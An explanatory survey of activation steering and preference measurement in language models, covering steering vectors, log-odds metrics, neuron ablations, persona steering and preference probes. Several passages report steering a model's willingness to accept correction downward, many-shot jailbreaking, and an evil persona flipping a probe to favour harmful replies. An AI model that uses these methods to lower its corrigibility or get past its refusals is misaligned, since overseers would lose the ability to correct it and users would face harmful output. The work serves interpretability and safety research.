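# Editing intermediate-layer representations to change the preferences a language model expresses

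## What is edited, and what counts as a preference?

Activation steering changes how a language model answers by editing the intermediate values it computes, without changing its trained weights or the prompt. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, less toxic, and more or less flattering to users, and to change which of two tasks a model picks. A model's *preference* here means its measured tendency to give one answer or pick one option over another. The term does not imply that the model feels anything about either.

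### From a prompt to a probability

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a test question in which a model's developers say they would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and ask whether it consents. Answer (A) is yes and answer (B) is no. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list is the token's first hidden state. In GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, each hidden state has 1,600 numbers.

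The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2). Each layer has two parts. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. Neither replaces the hidden state. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, as the equations in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) show. In simplified form:

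h ← h + Attention(h, hidden states of earlier tokens)

h ← h + MLP(h)

The running total is called the residual stream, a description that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *Tracr* (2023) compares it to a memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. Each component adds its output to the stream, so a researcher who adds her own vector at some layer is doing the same kind of thing. Later layers take the sum as their input, regardless of where each part of it came from.

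After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's hidden state into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose the logit for "A" is 1.2 and the logit for "B" is 0.4. Considering only those two tokens,

P(A) = e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.4) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.69.

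So the model gives about 69% to consenting and 31% to refusing. The gap between the logits, 0.8, is also the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio 0.69/0.31. Other tokens also have some probability, but they reduce the probabilities of both answers by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. For a longer answer, the model appends each new token to the text and runs the whole computation again.

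### The edit itself

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector to the hidden state at one intermediate layer. In the notation of Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, stripped of its indices, it is

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the hidden state, v is the steering vector, which has the same number of entries as h, and α is the strength. In a toy example with h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), v = (0.2, 0.1, −0.4) and α = 2, the edited state h + αv is (0.9, −0.8, 1.2). A negative strength moves the hidden state in the opposite direction. Researchers usually compute v by comparing hidden states on texts that show a trait with those on texts that show its opposite. They must also choose the layer and the tokens at which to add it. Gadgil and colleagues add it at the last token, while Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt.

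Nishant Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors in 2022 by running a separate optimisation for each one, and the method took its present shape in 2023. In June, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) shifted the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention component, before they reached the residual stream. This raised Alpaca's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In August, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which required no optimisation and only one pair of prompts. It subtracted the hidden states for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference while the model wrote. In October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named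 the wider area and divided it into reading representations and controlling them. Its control methods included adding or subtracting a vector and deleting the part of the hidden state that lies along v. In December, Panickssery and colleagues published Contrastive Activation Addition, which averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and tested it on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat.

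Rewriting the prompt also indirectly changes hidden states, since each one depends on the text before it. But the extra words require computation each time and take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that an edit adds no tokens. They also contrast it with fine-tuning, which changes the weights and can make a model lose abilities. An edit leaves the weights alone, and setting α to zero restores the original model exactly.

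Editing and retraining are closely related mathematically. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) starts from the fact that many steps inside a model have the form Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix, h is the incoming numbers, and b is a constant called the bias. Adding a steering vector v, scaled by α, to the result is the same as replacing b with b + αv. Fine-tuning can also replace W with W + ΔW, which shifts the result by ΔW·h, an amount that varies with the input. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, builds ΔW from two thin matrices. For a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix, the steering vector has 1,600 adjustable numbers, a rank-8 LoRA update has 25,600, and a full update of the matrix and its bias has about 2.56 million.

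A plain steering vector is small, but it moves every hidden state by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the prompt. Zou and colleagues considered this a drawback from the start. They found that recomputing the vector for each input from a pair of contrasting prompts made a much stronger edit but required extra computation for every answer.

### Log-odds between two fixed answers, and steerability

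The most direct measure of a preference compares the model's probabilities for two answers fixed in advance. For multiple-choice questions, this means subtracting the alternative's logit from the target answer's, as above. Tan and colleagues shuffle which letter stands for the target answer so that the steering vector does not just encode a preference for the letter A. Others report the target answer's probability instead. When Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat on questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification), the average probability of the corrigible answer over 50 held-out questions was 0.57 without an edit, 0.83 at a strength of 1 and 0.45 at a strength of −1.

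Probability and log-odds always rank two results in the same order, since one rises whenever the other does. Tan and colleagues prefer log-odds because they expect log-odds to vary more linearly with the hidden state. On the log-odds scale, equal pushes also appear as equal changes, wherever the model starts. A gain of 1 in log-odds takes a model from 69% to 86%, but it takes a model that starts at 98.2% only to 99.3%, so in percentages the second edit seems to have done almost nothing.

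The same comparison works for whole sentences. Xu and colleagues use the prompt "Write a short review for this restaurant", with one answer that praises the food and service and another that complains about them. They treat the probability of each answer as a product of two factors:

P(praise) = P(competent answer) × P(positive preference)

P(complaint) = P(competent answer) × P(negative preference)

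The first factor is task competence, the ability to produce a coherent and relevant review, whether positive or negative. Dividing the first line by the second cancels this factor, and the logarithm of the result is the preference log-odds. This measure distinguishes a model that has come to favour praise from one that has started to produce gibberish. It assumes, as Xu and colleagues state, that preference and competence are independent for a given prompt. The two reviews also need to be equally well written, or a difference in quality will be mistaken for a difference in preference.

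Steerability condenses many such measurements into one number. Tan and colleagues measure the mean log-odds for the target answer at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, fit a straight line through the seven points by least squares, and take its slope. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, the slope reduces to

steerability = (1/7) × Σ α·m(α),

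where m(α) is the mean log-odds at strength α. Suppose the log-odds starts at 0.8 and climbs by 0.6 at every step. The steerability is then 1.2, and the model's probability of consenting to speak more slang goes from 40% at a strength of −1, through 69% with no edit, to 88% at a strength of 1. A slope near zero means that the vector does little. A negative slope means that it pushes the model away from the target.

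Steerability depends on the length of the steering vector. Doubling v and halving α leaves the edited hidden state unchanged but doubles the slope, so steerabilities are comparable across studies only if the vectors share a scale. In its original form, the metric is also an average over inputs, so it can hide those on which the edit backfires. For example, slopes of 2 and −1 on two questions give a mean of 0.5. Gadgil and colleagues therefore compute the slope for each input separately and report the share of inputs with a positive slope. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) instead counts the inputs on which the edit lowers the log-odds relative to no edit.

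### Scores fitted to many pairwise choices

Log-odds compare two answers to one question. To learn how a model ranks hundreds of options, researchers ask it to choose between two at a time, then fit a score to each option. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked the model which of two states it would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, because a model's choice can depend on which option comes first.

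The result is a table of probabilities, such as 76% for x over y. Mazeika and colleagues then assume that each option has a score that varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that x beats y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.2, and both have a standard deviation of 0.8, the formula gives 76%. Fitting means adjusting every μ and σ until the predicted percentages lie as close as possible to the observed ones, and μ is then the option's preference score. Only differences between scores carry information, since adding 10 to every μ would change no prediction.

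The number of queries needed to ask about every pair grows quickly with the number of options. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked a model about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios 10 times each, for a total of 102,960 queries. A pool of 6,000 options would have almost 18 million pairs. For large sets, Mazeika and colleagues therefore choose pairs adaptively, favouring those whose answers are likely to be most informative.

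A fitted score is useful only if the model's choices are consistent. If a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models they tested, and concluded that these models have emergent value systems. The measurement depends only on the narrower claim that the models choose consistently enough for a score to summarise their choices.

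What the model chooses between also matters. Mazeika and colleagues ask about hypothetical states of the world, so they record stated preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) show the model two tasks in random order and have it choose which one to complete. This is closer to what economists call revealed preference, because the choice determines what the model does next.

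### Open-ended text, and whose preference it satisfies

Much of what people want from a model can't be tested with a fixed pair of answers, so free text is usually scored by a judge, either a person or another model. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one system's answer to a rival's. *β-DPO* (2024), for example, has GPT-4 compare two summaries of a forum post, explain its choice in a sentence and then name "A" or "B", with the order randomised each time. Panickssery and colleagues instead ask GPT-4 to rate each answer from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour they are steering. Such a rating measures the amount of flattery or refusal in a text but not the text's quality.

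Results on multiple-choice questions do not always carry over to free text. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and the effect did not carry over to open-ended answers. The effect of steering with a vector built from the same kind of questions did.

A reward model is an automatic judge that gives each answer a single number. It learns from human preference data, pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard assumption behind it, the Bradley–Terry model:

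P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses. This is the same formula that turned two logits into a probability, so a reward gap of 0.8 again means 69%. The 69% now describes the people who labelled the data. A developer can use such data to retrain a model, either by fitting a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning or, in the shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues introduced and called DPO, by adjusting the weights directly so that the preferred response in each pair becomes relatively more probable.

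Log-odds and preference scores measure what the model tends to say or pick, while win rates and rewards, at least as developers use them in tuning, measure how well its text pleases someone else. Mazeika and colleagues warn against conflating reward models with a model's own values. The two kinds of measure are related, because tuning on human labels also changes what the model picks, but one can rise without the other. For example, an edit that makes a model write glowing restaurant reviews raises its preference log-odds for praise, but diners may not prefer to read those reviews, and a judge looking for useful ones might mark them down.

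## Why does changing a hidden state change the answer?

A language model computes its logits by multiplying the last hidden state by a matrix, so the log-odds between two answers depend on the numbers in that state. Adding a vector at an intermediate layer changes those numbers, partly because the vector stays in the residual stream and partly because it changes what later layers compute. When the edit is small, its effect on the log-odds is roughly proportional to its strength.

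### The effect of a small edit

The final matrix has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The logit for a token is the dot product of its row with the final hidden state: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The log-odds between tokens A and B is the difference between their logits, so

log-odds = u_A·h − u_B·h = (u_A − u_B)·h,

where u_A and u_B are the two rows and h is the final hidden state.

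At an intermediate layer the relationship is more complicated, since the hidden state still has to pass through the remaining layers. But any smooth function looks like a straight line over a short enough distance. Close to a given hidden state h, therefore,

log-odds ≈ w·h + b.

The vector w has one entry for each entry of h, which gives the amount by which the log-odds rises when that number rises by a small unit. The constant b covers everything else. Replacing h with the edited state h + αv gives

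w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v).

The edit adds α(w·v) to the log-odds.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, h = (1, 2), with w = (0.5, −0.6) and b = 0. The log-odds for the target answer is 0.5 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.7, so its probability is 33%. Now add v = (1, 0) with strength α = 3. The hidden state becomes (4, 2), the log-odds becomes 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the probability rises to 69%. The log-odds increased by α(w·v) = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is enough to make the target the more likely answer.

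The slope w·v is the steerability defined in the previous section, here 0.5. It depends on the direction of v as well as its length. The vector (0, 1) would lower the log-odds by 0.6 for each unit of strength. The vector (6, 5) is almost eight times as long as (1, 0) but would have no effect, because 0.5 × 6 − 0.6 × 5 = 0. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, a vector chosen at random is nearly at right angles to any given w, so it has little effect for its length. A useful steering vector lines up with w, either by chance or because someone computed it to do so.

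### Two routes to the output

The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added at one layer is still part of the total at the last layer. If this direct route were the edit's only effect, the edit would shift the log-odds by α(u_A − u_B)·v, ignoring a rescaling step discussed below.

The edit nearly always changes what later layers compute, too. Their attention and MLP components take the edited state as input, so they add different outputs to the stream. The final hidden state is therefore the original one, plus αv, plus the changes in those outputs. The vector w includes both the direct effect of αv and its effect through later layers. In the toy example, suppose that the final matrix alone gives the first entry a weight of 0.1. Then the direct effect accounts for 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of the shift, and the later layers produce the other 1.2.

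Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, measured the two routes by asking a model to pick a number within a range, a task with no wrong answers. They edited a single MLP neuron. Each neuron produces one number, its activation z, and adds z times a fixed vector v to the residual stream. Setting z to zero removes that contribution, so it is an edit of the usual form with strength −z.

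In Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, neuron 8172 was selected in layer 29 (the thirtieth of 36, counting from zero). The test prompts asked for a number from 1 to 40 in 16 new wordings, with 32 replies sampled for each. Zeroing the neuron raised the share of replies that were "17" from 0.02 to 0.77. Zeroing a different neuron in Qwen3-8B raised the share from 0.15 to 0.95.

For comparison, Huang and Liu zeroed 100 random neurons whose fixed vectors were as long as the selected neuron's. None of these raised the model's probability of 17 by more than 0.003. The selected neuron's effect was much larger, but the control is weaker than it looks because a neuron's contribution is its activation times its vector, and they matched only the vectors' lengths. Zeroing a random neuron that was barely active would have removed almost nothing. They had also chosen neuron 8172 because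 zeroing it raised the probability of 17 the most in this range, so the new wordings test only whether the effect survives rephrasing. The same search found no single neuron that met their criterion in Qwen3-14B or in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

To separate the neuron's direct effect from its effect through later layers, Huang and Liu took two wordings for which zeroing the neuron changed the reply from 23 to 17. They then added up what each component contributed to the gap between the model's scores for 2 and 1 as the first digit. The loss of the neuron's own contribution made up about 7% of the change in that gap, and altered outputs from the MLPs in layers 32 to 35 made up about 87%. They calculated these shares from recorded values and did not block each MLP in turn to confirm them. Still, most of the neuron's effect came from how later layers responded, even though only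 six follow it, and an edit in the middle of the model passes through many more.

Later layers can also partly cancel an edit. In the range from 21 to 40, the full effect of a small change to the same neuron was only about a third as large as its direct effect. In another test, two interventions on attention heads in layer 33 had almost the same direct effect on the choice between two digits (0.022 and 0.023 in log-odds), but their final effects were 0.153 and 0.034. When Huang and Liu held the outputs of the last two MLPs fixed, the difference between the final effects shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025, so those MLPs caused nearly all of it.

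### How an edit outlasts the token where it happens

An edit at one token can also affect words that the model writes later. At each layer, attention stores two vectors for every token: a key, which helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. Editing a token's hidden state changes the keys and values computed from it in the following layers, and these remain stored after the edit ends.

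Qwen3-4B normally answers 17 to the prompt "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." Huang and Liu raised the activation of neuron 8172 at the last token before the answer, then removed the edit before the model processed anything further. The model still wrote "1" as its first digit, but the second digit changed from 7 to 5. Restoring the unedited keys and values for that one token in layers 30 to 35 brought back 17 and the original probabilities. Layers 32 and 33 alone accounted for about 68% of the effect on the log-odds.

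The edit changed the answer only because 7 and 5 were nearly tied as the second digit. The log-odds of 7 over 5 was 0.39 before the edit and −0.03 after it. With another wording and a strength 5% higher, the edit lowered the log-odds by a similar amount, from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed at 17. Huang and Liu chose the first prompt from results for 18 prompts because its answer changed, so we can't estimate from it how often such switches happen. But the comparison illustrates why an edit can have a steady effect on log-odds and still change few answers.

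With more than two possible answers, an edit can also raise the odds of one answer over another while making both less likely. The same edit raised the log-odds of 17 over 23 by 0.40, which would count as a success for 17 on a two-answer test. But the probability of 17 fell from 0.60 to 0.49, while that of 15 rose from 0.40 to 0.51, making 15 the most likely answer. The log-odds of 17 over 23 still rose because the probability of 23, which was almost zero to begin with, fell by a larger proportion.

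### Why the straight line is only an approximation

The formula w·h + b is only an approximation because several steps after the edit are nonlinear. MLPs apply a curved function to their activations, and attention uses a softmax to decide how much weight each earlier token receives. As a result, w changes with the hidden state and differs between prompts.

The number task provides evidence that a neuron's effect depends on the prompt. Huang and Liu compared the same neuron's effects on the first digit across seven number ranges, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two effects point in exactly the same direction. In Qwen3-4B, the average similarity was 0.996 for direct effects and 0.66 for full effects, which include the response of later layers.

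Normalisation also makes the log-odds change nonlinearly with the strength of the edit. Before a component reads the hidden state, and again before the final matrix, most current models divide the state by the root mean square of its entries. In the toy example, h = (1, 2) has a root mean square of 1.58, so the log-odds after normalisation is −0.7/1.58 = −0.44. At a strength of 3, the edited state (4, 2) has a root mean square of 3.16, and the log-odds is 0.25. At a strength of 30, the log-odds would be 14.3 without normalisation but is only 0.65 with it, and it stays below 0.71 however strong the edit is. This is because lengthening the added vector also increases the divisor, so only the direction of the hidden state matters.

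Xu and colleagues leave normalisation out of their account of steering for simplicity, but they still found the pattern that these arguments suggest. Preference log-odds rose almost linearly at small strengths, then the curve bent and flattened. A later section describes what happens to the quality of the answers at these higher strengths.

### The same change made through the weights

Adding αv to the result of a step Wh + b, with weights W and bias b, is the same as changing the bias to b + αv. (This b is separate from the constant in the log-odds formula.) If the step has no bias, b is zero and the edit supplies one. The equivalence is complete when the edit applies at every token, as a bias does. Adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt is like changing the bias for that token alone.

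Xu and colleagues put steering and two kinds of weight change into one expression:

new output = (W + α₁ΔW)h + (b + α₂Δb).

The shift in the hidden state is therefore α₁ΔW·h + α₂Δb. The methods differ in which parts of this expression they use.

| Method | What it changes | Shift in the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | the bias only | αΔb |
| LoRA | the weights, through two thin matrices B and A | αBA·h |
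| Local weight fine-tuning | the weights and the bias at one place | α(ΔW·h + Δb) |

In practice, weight changes and steering vectors differ in whether the shift depends on h. Suppose a LoRA update has a BA·h that keeps the first entry of h and sets the second to zero. For h = (1, 2) the shift is (1, 0), the same as the steering vector in the earlier example. For h = (−1, 2) it is (−1, 0), which pushes the log-odds the opposite way. The steering vector adds (1, 0) in both cases. A weight change can therefore respond to the input where it is made, while a steering vector's effect can vary with the input only through later layers.

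Xu and colleagues applied all three methods at varying strengths at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google, and at layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The preference curves had nearly the same shape across methods. This makes sense if all three produce a shift at one layer that the same later layers process. The result covers only weight changes confined to a single layer. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts many layers at once, and a single added vector may not reproduce its effect.

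### An edit as a change in prior belief

People can also change a model's answers by putting examples in the prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) describe prompting and steering with one equation, based on Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis and its opposite, Bayes' rule on the log scale is

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

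In this account, the hypothesis is that the current conversation calls for a certain persona. The prior odds describe how plausible that hypothesis was beforehand, and the likelihood ratio describes how strongly the evidence favours it. Examples in the prompt supply evidence, and a steering vector changes the prior odds.

The argument for the second half starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in its hidden states. If the log-odds of a concept are a linear function of the hidden state, then moving the state along that concept's direction adds an amount to the log-odds proportional to the strength of the edit. This is the derivation above with a concept in place of an answer. The added amount is the same for every prompt, just as a prior adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the evidence.

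For the evidence, the simplest assumption would be that every example counts equally. Earlier work had found diminishing returns, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow as a power of the number of examples, N:

log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−d).

Here b is the log prior odds without an edit, a is the effect of one unit of strength, γ is the weight of the evidence, and d determines how quickly additional examples lose value.

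Suppose b = −4, γ = 0.8 and d = 0.5, so that the evidence grows with the square root of N. With no edit, the persona starts at a probability of about 2% and takes 25 examples to reach even odds, because 0.8 × √25 = 4. An edit that adds 1.6 to the log-odds reduces that to 9 examples, and one that subtracts 1.6 raises it to 49. The transition can seem abrupt because the log-odds rises gradually, while the probability stays near zero for many examples and then climbs quickly around even odds.

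Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement, and used five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 examples of answers in character. They built the steering vectors by Contrastive Activation Addition, fitted the four constants for each persona, and predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98. Correlation is a lenient test for curves that climb from near 0 to near 1, but the equation also predicted how many examples the model needed to reach the crossover, with a correlation of 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues suggest using such predictions to anticipate many-shot jailbreaking, in which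 a user fills a long prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour until the model produces it too.

The equation held only within limits, roughly −3 to 3 for the first three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Steering had no clear effect in some models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues could not tell whether these models represent the personas differently or the steering vectors were poor.

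The data support the claim that an edit and a set of examples make separate contributions to the log-odds, which add up. A developer can therefore use a stronger edit with fewer examples, or the reverse, and an edit that seems harmless with a short prompt may change the model's answer when the prompt already supplies most of the log-odds needed. The fit supports less than the word "belief" might suggest. It uses averages over many questions, so an edit that helps on most questions and backfires on a few would look the same as one that helps a little on all of them. The equation also can't distinguish a changed prior from a fixed extra piece of evidence, since both add a constant.

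### Components that push in opposite directions

If later layers can amplify or cancel an edit, it helps to know what they were doing before the edit. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some components of a model may already be computing the preferred answer while others push the model towards a different one. The paper calls this residual competition because all the components add to the same residual stream.

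To test a component, they measure the target answer's advantage over the alternative, set the component's output to zero, let the rest of the model recompute, and measure the advantage again. The component's effect is the first measurement minus the second. If the advantage falls from 2.0 to 1.2, the effect is +0.8, and the component was supporting the target. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the effect is −0.5, and the component was working against the target. By this rule, neuron 8172 had a negative effect on the answer 17 in the range from 1 to 40, since removing its output made 17 more common.

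Zhang and colleagues applied the test to 300 questions from ConFiQA, each with a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. They took the passage's answer as the target and zeroed the attention output of each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, one at a time. On 283 questions, at least one layer supported the target and at least one other opposed it, each by more than 0.5 logits.

In one example, the model was given a passage stating that Kering, a French luxury company, owns Arsenal F.C. Asked who owns the club, the model answered "Kering". Removing attention in layer 1 would have raised that answer's advantage by 6.8, while removing it in layer 30 would have lowered the advantage by 1.8. A model can thus give the target answer even when some of its components greatly reduce that answer's advantage. These effects do not add up to the total advantage, because zeroing attention in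 an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

Two other tasks gave different results. In IMDb, the target is a positive film review, and in TL;DR, it is the forum-post summary that people preferred.

| Task | Components zeroed one at a time | What the score measures | Threshold each way | Inputs with effects both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 32 attention layers | gap in logit margins between two answers | 0.5 | 283 of 300 |
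| IMDb | 160 attention heads | sentiment of the generated text, from −1 to 1 | 0.01 | 28 of 300 |
| TL;DR | 128 attention heads | gap in average log-probability per token between two summaries | 0.02 | 289 of 300 |

The counts can't rank the tasks precisely, because the scores have different units, the thresholds are arbitrary points on each scale, and the tests covered different numbers of components. Still, by the standard used for IMDb, an average of 52 heads clearly supported positive sentiment and none clearly opposed it.

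A component's role can also change with the question. On ConFiQA, attention in layer 14 supported the target by more than 0.5 on 40% of the questions and opposed it by more than 0.5 on 29%, though its average effect was only +0.07. Of the 32 layers, 23 had effects larger than 0.5 in each direction on at least a tenth of the questions. A fixed edit that suppresses such a layer will help on some inputs and hurt on others.

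Zhang and colleagues then compared the original model with a published version trained with DPO to follow the passage. In a broader test, DPO had raised the share of outputs containing the passage's answer from 59% to 89%. The average effect changed sign in 8 of the 32 layers. After DPO, 11 layers still opposed the target on average, and for 8 of those the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Retraining can therefore make a preference much more reliable without removing the components that work against it. An edit can also succeed by strengthening the support or weakening the opposition, without teaching the model anything new. Zhang and colleagues used their measurements to decide where to train small edits, which later sections describe.

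A score can shift without changing what the model writes, so the researchers also compared complete answers. They zeroed one attention head in layer 17, whose average effect on the target was −0.39, and ran 866 test questions. An automatic check flagged 36 possible changes. The researchers read the full answers with and without the head, then selected ten cases. In one, the passage named Tim Story as the director of the 2001 film *Planet of the Apes*. The original model rejected this and correctly named Tim Burton. Without the head, it answered Tim Story, "according to the text". The ten cases show that one head can decide an answer, but they were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

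### What a successful edit proves

If a researcher runs the same prompt twice and the only difference is one value changed in the second run, that change caused any difference in the output. The experiments above therefore show that certain neurons, heads and layers can affect a preference on the prompts tested, but not that those components produce the model's choice when nothing is edited.

In the switch from 17 to 15, for example, replacing the output of one attention head in layer 33 brought back the answer 17. Replacing the outputs of the other 31 heads in the layer, and leaving that one alone, also brought back 17, so the first result doesn't show that this one head controls the choice. When two answers are nearly tied, several different interventions can each be enough to change the answer.

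Huang and Liu also tested whether neuron 8172 explains differences that arise without any edit. Qwen3-4B distributes its choices differently when prompted to pick each number with equal probability. If the neuron accounted for that difference, copying its activation from one prompt into the other should shift the answers to match. On a scale where 0 means no movement towards the other prompt's distribution and 1 means a complete match, the average result was 0.009. In a related test, they compared ordinary requests with requests for a random number. Copying the neuron's activation gave −0.06, a slight shift in the wrong direction, while copying the whole hidden state at layer 29 gave 0.42. Much of the information that distinguishes the two requests is therefore present at that layer, but almost none of it is in this neuron.

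The neuron isn't dedicated to choosing numbers, either. Zeroing it changed the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.01 on average across 571 arithmetic problems with answers from 1 to 30. But the change was more than 0.05 on 3.4% of the problems, and the largest was 0.62. So an edit that seems narrowly targeted can still disrupt a few unrelated answers.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, evidently has a strong influence on the preference for 17, but not in a consistent direction. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compared models before and after this training. For numbers up to 30, the probability of 17 rose from 0.07 to 0.98 in Qwen3-4B but fell from 0.18 to 0.0004 in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. It rose in ten of the model pairs and fell in five. Huang and Liu do not establish how their model acquired the preference or which earlier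 computations set the neuron's activation.

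## Do models represent how much they favour an option?

The edits described so far mostly target one particular answer, such as a number or the owner of a football club. Several research groups have looked for a more general direction in the hidden states, one that represents how much a model favours any given option. They found directions in Gemma-3-27B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that predict the model's choices, and they could change those choices by editing along them. One direction can therefore be enough to settle a choice, but it is much less clear whether an unedited model relies on that direction.

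### Descriptive and evaluative representations

When a model reads a request to prove a theorem, its hidden states contain a descriptive representation of the request as a maths task. An evaluative representation would record how favourable the task is to the model in the current context. Gilg and colleagues give the example of ice cream, which a system might represent as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative).

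It is easy to mistake a probe that detects certain kinds of request for one that measures how much the model favours an option. By default, Gemma ranks requests for help with bribery or false medical claims near the bottom of its preferences, so a probe that only detected such requests would still predict many of its choices.

Gilg and colleagues therefore ask for three kinds of evidence. An evaluative representation should predict the model's choices, including choices among kinds of task not used to fit the probe. Its response to a fixed task should change when the model's preference for that task changes. Editing the representation should also change the model's choice.

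### Predicting choices

The researchers assembled 6,000 tasks from five public collections, which include real ChatGPT conversations, competition maths and harmful requests. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a preference score to each one. Then they showed the model each task by itself, recorded the hidden state h near the end of the user's message, and fitted a linear probe on 4,000 of the tasks:

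predicted score = w·h + b.

They call w the preference vector. The probe is given only one task at a time, so it can't learn the outcome of a particular comparison.

On new tasks, the probe's predicted scores correlated with the measured scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The researchers also sorted the tasks into 14 topics and tested the probe on each topic after training it on the other 13. The correlations fell only to 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen, so the probe's predictions did not depend only on which topics each model favours.

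A probe could still predict preferences well if the model's activations only described each task in detail. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate model that turns text into numbers for search and comparison. That output reflects a task's content but not Gemma's internal processing of it. The second probe's predictions were worse for both models, and the gap widened on unseen topics. The encoder is a demanding baseline but not a purely descriptive one, because its probe was also trained on the preference scores.

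### Following a change in preference

The second test holds the task fixed and changes the model's preference with a prompt. When the researchers added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or the opposite, changes in the probe's score for tasks about the named subject correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In a more precise version, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, from a fascination with some subject to a dislike of it. Among 50 tasks, the one on that subject showed the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

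The prompt in these experiments includes the character's likes, so the probe could be responding to the match between the prompt and the task rather than to how much the model favours the task. Results from prompts with conflicting preferences make this less likely. If a character loves maths and hates cheese, the prompt does not determine how much it should favour a maths problem about cheese. The probe's output still correlated with the model's choices in such cases, at 0.86 and 0.88 in two versions of the test.

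Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play an evil persona, Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic and supplied a ready-made reply fulfilling each request. They read the probe's score at the end of each reply and subtracted the harmless request's score from the harmful one's.

| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
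|---|---|---|
| Gemma's hidden states | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

In Gemma, the direction learned from the default assistant's choices flipped sign under the evil persona, giving harmful replies the higher score. Aura, a persona of an AI that claims to have experiences, reduced the gap without reversing it, so not every persona prompt causes the flip.

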